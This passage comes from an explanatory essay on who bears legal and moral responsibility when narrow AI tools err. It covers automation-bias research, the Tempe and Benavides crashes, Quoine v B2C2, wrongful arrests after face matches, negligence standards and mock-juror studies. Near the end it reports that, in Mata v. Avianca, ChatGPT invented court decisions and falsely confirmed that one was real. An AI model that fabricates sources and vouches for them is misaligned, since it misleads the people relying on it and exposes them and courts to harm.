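| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that the system had labelled wrongly. These radiologists were trained to read the images, could see them and had the authority to disagree. The results may not carry over to hospitals, because the system's suggestions were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate and no patient's health was at stake.

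*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach et al., 2025) found a much smaller effect. In the study, 28 trained pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

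The two figures measure different things, so they are not competing estimates of the same rate. Still, committing to an answer before they saw the program's may have protected the pathologists. If so, a hospital can give its staff more control by hiding the program's output until they have made a first reading.

Training people to check an AI system's output may not stop its errors from misleading them. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to check its output critically. The doctors worked through six written cases with advice from a chatbot. Those who received sound advice scored 85% on average for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73%. A chatbot is a general-purpose system that presents its errors in fluent prose, so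 the marks a narrow system makes on a scan might be easier to resist. But the trial makes it hard for a deployer to argue that a training course is enough.

Research on drivers focuses on how long they need to take over from an automated system. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average, though the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or looking away from the road, and less time if the situation was urgent. In a simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), 26 people took between 2 and 26 seconds to take over at motorway speed when there was no emergency.

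In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, less than the fastest average response time in any of those experiments and too late for any operator to use. Vasquez's only real chance was to see Herzberg herself, and even an attentive person would have had only two to four seconds to do so.

A driver who is watching the road may still fail to respond. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018), 76 people supervised a highly reliable assisted car on a test track for about half an hour, until it failed to react to a stationary car or a large bag in its path. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of them (28%) still crashed while looking at the object, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it. Telling some drivers about the system's limits did not prevent the crashes.

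These 21 people were following the instructions that a manual gives drivers. If more than a quarter of attentive drivers fail in this way after half an hour, it is hard to call any one of them negligent, and a manufacturer that relies on such drivers for safety knows roughly how often they will fail.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the person inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system may similarly absorb the moral and legal blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The operator is easy to blame because they were the last person who could have acted, even if they had little control.

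One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators thought the valve was shut and made decisions that worsened the accident. Early accounts emphasised human error. The operators had authority, training and some time, but they lacked information because of how somebody else had designed the light.

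Tempe fits this pattern in its outcome, since Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat, ended up with a criminal record and the company faced no charge. It fits less well on control, because Vasquez was not looking at the road, whereas the Three Mile Island operators were watching their instruments, which gave misleading readings.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He found that people are mostly unable to provide this oversight, because they defer to bad advice and override good advice. He also found that the promise of oversight makes agencies more comfortable adopting systems they could not otherwise defend, while shifting the blame for errors to front-line staff.

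Green wants an agency to show first that an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and to produce evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm as proposed. The public or its representatives should then be able to review that case before the agency goes ahead. His criticism would apply to any rule that a person's mere presence satisfies, and it is a fair test of the oversight duties in the EU's AI Act, which a later section discusses.

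A good argument for still blaming operators is that some of them choose not to pay attention, rather than gradually losing focus. Vasquez started a television show on a public road, in a car she knew to be experimental, when her employer was paying her to watch the road. McGee made a call, looked for his phone and kept his foot on the accelerator, after 23 lockouts for not paying enough attention. The research on complacency concerns people who try to keep watching and fail, so it does not excuse someone who decides not to try, just as the effect of alcohol on reactions does not excuse a drunk driver.

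This reply justifies blaming the operator, but it does little to excuse the company, because blaming one party does not leave less blame for another. Companies know that some supervisors will stop trying, especially when the machine works well for weeks. Uber had recordings that would have revealed phone use, and Tesla's software had counted McGee's strikeouts. An employer who leaves a night guard unchecked for a year may rightly dismiss the guard for sleeping, but still owes an explanation to a tenant who was burgled.

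### When supervision is only nominal

One way to decide whether responsibility should move away from the operator is to ask whether an ordinary conscientious person with the same authority, information, time and training would usually have prevented the harm. If so, the operator had control and is answerable for not using it. Otherwise, the supervision was nominal, and responsibility should move to whoever decided to rely on it. This is a moral test, but a court comes close to applying it when it asks what a reasonable driver or radiologist would have done.

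A person can have control over some parts of an event and not others. A conscientious operator in Tempe would probably have seen Herzberg, so Vasquez is to blame for not watching. But even that operator could not have acted on an alert that came 0.2 seconds before impact, so Uber alone is responsible for the design of the alert and the braking delay.

Who bears the responsibility depends on which condition was missing. The deployer usually controls time and authority, because it sets quotas and decides who may overrule the machine. The developer usually controls information, through the display, alerts and instructions. If the program shows "no abnormality" for scans it failed to process, the developer should be held responsible for the strokes that radiologists miss as a result. A private motorist has no deployer, so the manufacturer bears most of the responsibility that the driver does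 not.

Sometimes the supervisor had control and misused it, but the company could have predicted the misuse and easily prevented it. Benavides is one such case, and the jury's decision to divide responsibility between McGee, the driver, and Tesla seems right in principle, whatever the appeals court decides about the damages. If Tesla bore all the responsibility, drivers would conclude that their attention does not matter, but blaming only McGee would let Tesla keep treating a lockout that a driver can clear in seconds as a safeguard.

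A careful company may owe an explanation for a harm even if it is not to blame. Baum and colleagues defend "strict moral answerability", the view that a person who had an earlier opportunity to take precautions must explain and justify what happened, regardless of fault. They have in mind people who set AI agents to work and cannot watch every step, but the idea applies equally to a hospital, because the hospital chose the program, the staffing and the quota.

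A hospital can test whether its radiologists' supervision works without waiting for a patient to be harmed. It can slip scans with known strokes that the program has missed into the daily queue and count how many the radiologists catch. If radiologists at the hospital whose program misses about 30 strokes a year catch only a third of the planted cases, the hospital should expect about 20 real patients a year to go home untreated. Once it knows this, a radiologist's signature on the report does not excuse its decision to keep working that way.

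## Foreseeability: what a person must have been able to expect

A hospital that has tested its radiologists with planted scans knows roughly how many strokes they will miss. Few users of narrow AI run such tests, and after an accident many can truthfully say they never expected it. In negligence law, this helps them only if a reasonable person in their position would not have expected it either. The knowledge condition for moral blame raises a similar question about what they should have expected.

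### The kind of harm and the exact error

Courts usually ask whether a defendant should have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, not the exact way it came about. In the British case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left a manhole open and unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed his claim because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion was not.

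Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends largely on how a court describes the kind of harm. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cover fell into a bath of molten chemicals, which erupted and burned a worker. The employer could have foreseen a splash, but the English Court of Appeal treated an eruption as a different kind of accident, so the worker lost.

In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, a paper about AI agents, Abungu (2026) expects the same dispute in AI cases, with plaintiffs describing the risk in general terms and defendants concentrating on the particular error. Abungu argues that a developer should not escape liability merely because the harm came about in a novel or obscure way. Suppose the stroke program misses a stroke because a metal hair clip left streaks across the scan. The developer's lawyer will say that nobody could have expected a hair clip to do this, and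 the patient's lawyer will say that the program missed a stroke. The patient's description is better because the main precaution, a careful reading by a radiologist, is the same whatever makes the program fail. The patient's case is also helped by the program doing only one thing, which leaves few kinds of failure to foresee.

A tool that errs once in 1,000 uses will make about 1,000 errors in a million uses. If the errors are independent, the total will almost certainly fall between 900 and 1,100, though no one can predict which uses will go wrong. A developer that sells the tool for a million uses can therefore be sure of many errors. A clinic that uses it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one error, and a doctor who uses it ten times has about a 1% chance.

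The legal scholar Andrew Selbst takes a contrary view, reported in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026). He thinks that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless people can see how the system works. His view is most convincing for the operator. A doctor who knows that one output in 1,000 is wrong, but can't tell which, can only check them all or trust them all. The developer and the deployer are better placed, because they can act on the overall error rate without knowing which outputs are wrong. A developer can lower the rate, and a hospital can pay for second readings.

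Monash Lens' *The rise of the 'machine defendant'* warns that developers might avoid both civil and criminal liability by arguing that they could not reasonably have foreseen the damage. Rane (2026) argues that the creators of AI, unlike consumers, know to expect unexpected behaviour. That is true, but this general expectation can't be the whole test of foreseeability, because every harm would then pass it.

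### Quoine v. B2C2

A leading case on what a programmer should have expected is a contract law case, *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). The Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whether a trading firm could keep the profits of trades that no human had chosen to make.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed about 98% of the exchange's market-making orders, which are standing offers that other traders can accept. On 13 April 2017 its staff changed some passwords but forgot to make matching changes to the program that placed those orders. The program stopped, and over the next six days the exchange ran short of offers.

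B2C2, another market-maker, used software that normally set its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had written almost all of the software and included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, so that the program could keep running if there were too few orders. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

On 19 April the exchange's software calculated, from the few orders left, that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the approximately 12 bitcoin it would have received at the market rate.

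Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the two customers had bought by mistake. A Singapore court can undo a contract if one side knew that the other was mistaken about a basic term. It may also do so if that side only should have known and behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

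By four to one, the judges looked to Boonen's knowledge. His program was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output, and it could do only what he had written it to do. The majority considered what he knew from the time he wrote the code until the trades took place. A programmer who discovered a fault later and let the program run to profit from it would therefore not escape responsibility.

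The majority also adopted something close to the kind-of-harm rule. They wrote that "programmers are not expected to be prophets", so Boonen did not need to foresee the forgotten program changes. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept such a price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. They accepted the trial judge's finding that he had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 and thought such trades unlikely. In any case, they thought the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract.

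Quoine might have done better under the negligence test of what a reasonable person could have foreseen. Boonen knew that the exchange could run out of orders and that somebody's error was one possible cause. A reasonable programmer could have foreseen that a sale at 250 times the market price might result from a fault. That is much easier to show than knowledge that only a fault could cause such a sale.

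Jonathan Mance, who dissented, wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances of the trades would have thought. B2C2 had emailed Quoine at 6.15 on the morning after the trades, under the heading "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades because this would have harmed neither B2C2 nor anyone else. The majority answered that the traders had chosen to let algorithms make their contracts and had not negotiated a chance to review the results.

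Mance's test suits a dispute over a windfall, because B2C2 could still return the bitcoin once it understood what had happened. It would be a poor test of blame, since it includes facts that people learned too late to prevent anything, and almost any accident looks foreseeable when those facts are included.

### From written rules to learned ones

The trial judge in Quoine expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own". A stroke program can cause difficulty without one. If its developer has stopped it from learning, it may well be deterministic too. But nobody chose the rule that connects the brightness of the image to the score in the way that Boonen chose the number 10, so a court would find no programmer's intention behind that rule.

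A court could still ask what the developer knew about the training scans, the test results and the threshold for raising a flag. That knowledge is about kinds of error, such as missed strokes at the back of the brain, so it is more relevant to the negligence question than to the one in Quoine.

A system that keeps learning after sale is a harder case. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* raises the problem of whose state of mind should count when such a system makes a contract with no human involved. One answer is to extend the majority's point about later knowledge to whoever supervises the system while it learns. If nobody supervised it, a court could ask whether somebody should have.

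### Arrests after false face matches

Police in several American states have arrested people after face-matching software wrongly linked them to a crime. The software returns the faces in its database that most resemble the suspect's. An officer who receives a result has to decide how much to rely on it.

The officers had warnings, even if they had no error rates. Yu and Wessler, in *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests Due to Police Reliance*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), note that officers were told in department policies and official disclaimers that a match was not enough to justify an arrest. They also cite studies that found more false matches for people of colour, women, the young and the old. According to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, the best algorithms in recent US government tests show very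 small differences between groups.

Even a very accurate program can produce weak evidence when it searches a large database. If it wrongly matches one innocent person in a million and police search ten million photographs, they should expect about ten false matches. If the culprit is also in the database and the program finds them, a person picked at random from the matches has about a one in 11 chance of being guilty. If the culprit is not in the database, every match is wrong. The innocent people matched will also look like the culprit, so an officer who compares the faces by eye adds little evidence.

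Yu and Wessler describe the checks that police skipped. Michael Oliver had tattoos covering his arms, unlike the suspect. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. In Nijeer Parks's case, police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else. In at least seven cases, police put the matched person in a photo line-up among people who looked less like the suspect, and the witness chose the matched person. That choice largely repeated the program's match, though officers may have regarded it as independent confirmation.

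Robert Dillon is suing several Florida police agencies over his arrest on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026) alleges that police left important facts out of their warrant application, including that the suspect was a regular customer, that Dillon lived five hours away, and that a search of number-plate records found no trace of his car near the restaurant.

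The best-known settlement concerns Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020. The city paid $300,000 without admitting liability, according to the AI Incident Database, and the ACLU of Maryland dates the settlement to 2024. Detroit officers may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a face match and a photo line-up.

In Detroit, the same mistake became easier to foresee as it recurred. Police arrested Oliver in July 2019, six months before Robert Williams. By the time they arrested Woodruff in February 2023, Williams's lawsuit was nearly two years old, and the department should have been able to expect a third false match. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports that the force made 136 searches in 2021 and 100 in 2023. The OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits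 and Policy Changes* (2026) reports that searches have fallen 91% since 2023. Fewer searches mean fewer chances for error, but the figures don't show whether officers now check their matches more carefully.

In November 2026 Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio's claim against a detective to continue. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that police arrested Osorio in 2024 for cheque fraud, and that prosecutors dropped the case after he showed he was not at the bank. Meredith wrote that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they violated clearly established law. Osorio alleges that the department's policy treated face recognition matches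 only as leads. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided whether he is liable.

Counts of the known cases differ. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine as of March 2026, while the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) gave a total of 15 in June. The list that Yu and Wessler published in April omits Osorio and Jason Vernau, whom Miami police reportedly jailed for three days in 2024. The true total is probably higher, since few places require police to disclose their use of face matching. These counts can't be converted into an error rate without knowing how many searches police made. But a kind of harm can be foreseeable without being frequent, and 15 publicised arrests are enough to put any police department on notice.

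More than 20 American cities and other jurisdictions ban police from using facial recognition at all, and Indiana has written a protection similar to Detroit's into state law. A New Jersey legislative committee has approved a bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

### When knowledge and control are in different hands

Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, was wrongly jailed for six months over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had emailed a picture of the suspect to a national list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list ran it through face-matching software and replied with her name. The investigator told police in one county that the identification came from such software, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties learned only that someone had "recognized" her.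 The detectives who could seek her arrest therefore knew much less about the evidence than the person who ran the search.

Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor's *Locating fault for AI harms* (2025) addresses this sort of problem with a systems theory of foreseeability, care and causation that covers the whole chain of parties behind an AI system. As Reed and colleagues report, Fraser and Suzor argue that it makes sense to hold a party accountable only if it knows of the risk and can control it at the same time. A developer that knows its stroke program is weak on scans from one type of scanner, and could warn its customers, meets both conditions. A hospital that has heard nothing about the weakness controls how it uses the program but doesn't know of the risk.

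Often one party has the knowledge and another has the control. Reed and colleagues point out that developers know their models' limits but not how people will use them. Firms that adapt a model for a particular purpose are often smaller and less technically capable. The organisation that uses the system understands its own work best but may never hear about weaknesses found earlier, sometimes because suppliers treat them as commercial secrets. If a party must have both the knowledge and the control to be responsible, then when a system harms a hospital patient, the developer can plead ignorance of the hospital's scanner, the hospital can plead ignorance of the model's weakness, and the patient has nobody to hold responsible.

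People can be responsible for what they failed to ask or pass on. The developer could have published its error rates for each type of scanner, and the hospital could have asked for them. Either step would have taken little effort and given the knowledge to those who had control. The detectives in Maryland could have asked who had recognised Kimberlee Williams and how, or checked whether she had been in the state. Social media posts indicated that she was in Oklahoma.

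The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that some customer-facing companies, perhaps small ones, will lack the power or access to address every risk. A small clinic cannot retrain a model, although it can refuse to buy one whose developer won't disclose its error rates. Other risks arise only when two products work together, so neither supplier could have reported them in advance. Reed and colleagues suggest dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, while keeping the organisation that uses the system primarily responsible. That organisation also needs a way to notice risks that appear only in use.

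### What people learn after release

Courts judge foreseeability by what a person should have known when they acted, so a mistake that is excusable at first can be careless once evidence has accumulated. If three hospitals report to the developer that its program missed strokes after a software update, the developer can no longer call a fourth miss unforeseeable. A hospital that receives a recall notice should know about the fault from then on, even if nobody there reads the notice. But a notice issued in June does not show that the hospital should have known about the fault in March.

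The error rate can also change while the program stays the same, because the data change. Engineers call this drift. A hospital might replace its scanner or start to receive older patients, so the program receives scans unlike those it was trained on. At the hospital whose program misses about 30 strokes a year, the number normally varies somewhat, but it would reach 50 by chance alone less than once in 1,000 years. Counting 50 misses in a year would therefore give the hospital strong evidence that something has changed. A hospital that does not count its misses lacks this evidence and may keep using the program as before.

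The second hospital can't plead ignorance if a reasonable hospital would have kept count. Constructive knowledge is the legal term for what a reasonable person would have known. Lawyers treat wilful blindness, which means shutting one's eyes to the obvious, more severely, and the judges in Quoine equated it with actual knowledge. A manager who stops an audit because its early results look bad is wilfully blind, while one who never thought to hold one has at most constructive knowledge. Without these rules, organisations would have a reason not to check, since any check might produce evidence against them.

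Failing to check for a danger counts against a party if it had a reason or a duty to check, a reasonable check would have revealed the danger, and it could then have done something about it. A police officer in Reno, Nevada, may meet all three conditions. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports the officer's testimony that the department's custom was to accept face matches from reputable businesses as identification. After a training session, the officer admitted that he would not make the same decision again. If one session was enough to change his mind, the department could have taught him the same thing before the arrest. A judge has allowed the arrested man, Jason Killinger, to add the city to his lawsuit over its training.

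A party that already collects the evidence has even less excuse, as in *Benavides*, where Tesla had a record of McGee's strikeouts. If no reasonable check would have revealed a fault, the party that missed it is usually not liable in negligence, and developers may have a separate defence for undiscoverable defects.

How much checking we can reasonably expect of someone depends on what they could learn from it. If a program misses 3% of strokes, a clinic that sees 20 stroke patients a year should expect fewer than one miss a year. If the rate rose to 10%, the clinic would expect two, and it could take several years to distinguish the increase from bad luck. A developer that collects results from 200 such clinics would expect the annual total to rise from about 120 to about 400, and would notice within weeks.

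## Fault: what careful use of an AI tool requires of professionals

A radiologist who knows that the stroke program misses 3% of strokes can expect it to miss one in their own patients eventually, but knowing this does not put them at fault when it happens. A patient who sues for negligence must show that the radiologist fell below the standard of care, which courts base largely on what other members of the profession do.

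### How courts set the standard of care

In England, under the 1957 case *Bolam*, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the doctor did. In 1997, in *Bolitho*, the House of Lords added that the supporting opinion must have a logical basis. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the National Health Service in England, confirms in its *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* that the two cases still govern claims involving AI. No ruling has yet clarified what the two cases require of a doctor who uses AI.

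*Bolam* gives doctors a lot of latitude while practice varies. If half of all radiologists read a scan before looking at the stroke program's output and the other half looked at the output first, either practice would probably have enough support. A department that stopped reading unflagged scans might also find a few doctors to defend it, but under *Bolitho* a judge could ask what evidence they had that the program's misses were rare enough.

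American courts have traditionally relied on custom too. In 2024 the American Law Institute (ALI), a private body whose summaries of the law many judges follow, revised its standard for medical negligence. According to ALI's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), the revised standard requires the skill and knowledge that similar clinicians regard as competent in comparable circumstances, and it sometimes lets a jury find that a customary practice falls short. Each state decides whether to adopt the revision, and many courts will keep relying on custom for now.

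Outside medicine, judges have overridden custom for much longer. In 1932 a federal appeals court in New York held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Tugs did not customarily carry radios, but the judge, Learned Hand, wrote that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a useful device. A patient could make the same argument against a hospital that refused to buy a cheap scan reader with an excellent record.

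### The Hand formula

Fifteen years after the tug case, Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, put the reasoning into algebra. A barge had broken away from a New York pier, struck a tanker's propeller and sunk. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking, because its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. Hand reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability *P* that the barge will break loose, the loss *L* that would follow, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

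*B* < *P* × *L*.

The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and so had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

Few precautions work every time, so it is better to compare the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the part of the expected loss that it would prevent. Suppose a radiologist is deciding whether to take a second look at a scan that the program has cleared.

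- The second look costs $5 of the radiologist's time.
- Without it, there is a 1 in 2,000 chance of a missed finding that causes a $50,000 loss, so the expected loss is $25.
- The second look catches 60% of misses, so it prevents $15 of expected loss.

The radiologist owes the patient a second look because it costs $5 and prevents $15 of expected loss. She would not owe a check that cost $20 and caught the same share of misses, even though the full expected loss is $25, because the check would still prevent only $15 of it. If the chance of a harmful miss were 1 in 10,000, the $5 look would prevent only $3 of expected loss, and she would not owe that either. The cost of the look equals the loss it prevents when the chance is 1 in 6,000.

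People can easily overestimate how many errors a check catches. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a study in which ten NHS breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the program missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. In the example, a $5 second look that caught 39% of misses would still be worthwhile, since it would prevent $9.75 of loss, but one that caught fewer than 20% would not.

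Courts seldom do this arithmetic. In a medical case, expert evidence about accepted practice usually matters more, and few people would agree on a dollar value for the use of an arm. The formula is also open to a moral objection, because it gives equal weight to a dollar the hospital saves and a dollar the patient loses, though the patient may get none of the saving. Even so, the formula explains why the same shortcut can be careless with one scan and acceptable with another.

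### Following or rejecting the tool's advice

A doctor can follow an AI tool's advice or reject it, and the advice can turn out to be right or wrong. The table shows when the doctor is likely to be liable under current American law, assuming the wrong choice injures the patient. "Accepted practice" means what a competent doctor would have done without the tool.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
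|---|---|---|
| Doctor follows it | Not liable, because the patient gets the right care | Probably liable if the advice departed from accepted practice, probably not if it matched |
| Doctor rejects it | Probably liable if the advice matched accepted practice, probably not if the doctor gave accepted care instead | Not liable, because the patient gets the right care |

Accepted practice matters more than the program's advice in judging fault. Suppose a program recommends five times the usual dose of a cancer drug. A doctor who follows this advice and poisons the patient will find it hard to defend the decision by pointing to the program. If the doctor gives the usual dose instead, they probably won't be found at fault, even if the larger one would have saved the patient.

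If a program that reads scans flags a bleed and the radiologist sees none, a court would compare the radiologist's response with what a competent radiologist does after such a flag. Accepted practice may include looking again or asking a colleague, even if the signs are too faint for most people to see at first.

These rules encourage doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told Medical Economics (2025) that the safest use for now is "as a confirmatory tool rather than a replacement for judgment". But legal safety does not settle the moral question. A doctor who believes the unusual dose would help but withholds it only for fear of a lawsuit puts their own interests before the patient's.

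As AI use becomes normal, expert witnesses will describe competent doctors as ones who use the tool. Doctors will then find it easier to defend themselves if they followed advice that proved wrong, but harder if they rejected advice that proved right. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* suggests that doctors could also be in breach for never consulting a high-performing AI tool. Medical Economics (2025) reports that the 18 American and European surgeons in focus groups held by Gerke's team did not yet regard AI as part of the standard of care, though many expected it to become so.

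The shift will probably be slow and vary from tool to tool. Many American courts protect a doctor who follows the practice of a respectable minority, even when most doctors have adopted a different one. A new standard also wouldn't require doctors to do whatever a tool recommends. A doctor who gave a child an adult's dose because a program had misread the child's age would be careless under any version of the standard.

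### Experiments with mock jurors

Juries decide most American malpractice cases that go to trial, so researchers have given members of the public invented cases and asked them to judge the doctor. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of 1,356. Most of the others had failed comprehension checks. Each participant read one of four versions of a case about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI program recommends either the standard dose of a drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and in every version the decision harms the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

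*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment, run in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 members of the German public and 248 German doctors. German courts appoint medical experts whose opinions often decide a case, so doctors' views matter there much as jurors' views do in the United States. The table gives the average ratings, with higher numbers for decisions judged more reasonable.

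| Advice and response | Americans, 2020 | Americans, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The published article prints the 6.07 as "60.07", an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.

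Every group gave its lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice, which is unsurprising because that doctor departed from both the program and accepted practice. When the program advises an unusual dose, legal doctrine favours the doctor who rejects the advice and gives standard care, but participants did not. In 2020, they rated that doctor slightly below the one who gave the unusual dose, and in all three later samples the two ratings were statistically equivalent.

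Tacconelli and colleagues consider their American results a successful replication, and the four ratings did fall in the same order. But the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. Doctors and hospitals can take the direction of the effect seriously without relying on its size.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied a different situation, in which a radiologist misses something that a program has found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) summarises the experiment, which appeared in *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 people considered invented lawsuits over a missed brain bleed and a missed abnormality in the chest. Some read nothing about AI. Others learned that a program had found the abnormality or had missed it too, and some of them also learned the program's error rate. For the brain bleed, the share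 who sided with the patient was:

- about 56% when the case did not mention AI;
- 50% when the program had missed the bleed too;
- nearly 75% when the program had found it;
- about 33% when the program had missed it and participants knew how often a scan it clears is in fact abnormal.

When a radiologist rejects a program's flag and the flag turns out to be right, that is weak evidence that the radiologist was careless. Suppose the program flags 100 scans and only ten contain a bleed. A good radiologist has to reject 90 of those flags, and will occasionally reject one that was right. Jurors hear about that mistake, but they don't hear about the 90 false flags unless a lawyer tells them. Bernstein found that participants judged radiologists more leniently after seeing error rates, so a defence lawyer has good reason to present those rates in evidence.

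The same research group published a follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, in *Nature Health* in March 2026. Its 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that an AI program had correctly flagged. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the program's output, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient. When the radiologist had also read it beforehand without AI, 52.9% did.

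This is a little odd, since the radiologist who read the scan twice missed the bleed both times. Participants may have taken the first reading as a sign of independent judgment, but the researchers did not examine their reasons. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, co-author Grayson Baird warns that radiologists have a growing incentive never to disagree with AI. Patients then go through the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests, and everyone pays for the tests.

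None of these experiments reproduces a trial. Participants read a short account alone, without hearing opposing experts or deliberating with other jurors. Some gave ratings on a scale rather than verdicts, and the percentages from the radiology studies reflect individual opinions, which a jury would have to reconcile. Each case also begins with an injured patient, so the results cannot show how often following or rejecting a tool's advice causes harm, which also affects a doctor's legal risk. Most real claims settle, but lawyers consider what a jury would do when they negotiate, so jurors' attitudes can still affect what patients receive.

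Real disputes have only begun to arise. Sánchez cites a report that NHS Resolution has received its first claims in which AI use may have been a factor. According to Patient Safety Learning, the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, received eight complaints about doctors' use of AI in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026. The Council closed six of the 2025 complaints at the first stage and investigated the other two.

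### Lawyers and invented citations

Courts have dealt with far more lawyers than doctors who trusted AI too much. The tool is usually a general-purpose chatbot, but using it only to find precedents is a narrow use. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury, and his lawyers filed a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked the chatbot whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. The lawyers stood by the decisions even after the court questioned whether they existed. Judge Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total. He did not object to lawyers using a reliable AI tool, but he held them responsible for the accuracy of what they filed.

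The problem has since grown rapidly. Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court has found or implied that somebody relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It held 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 9 June 2026 the total was 1,598, of which American Legal Blogger says 496 involved lawyers. Most of the others presumably involved people representing themselves.

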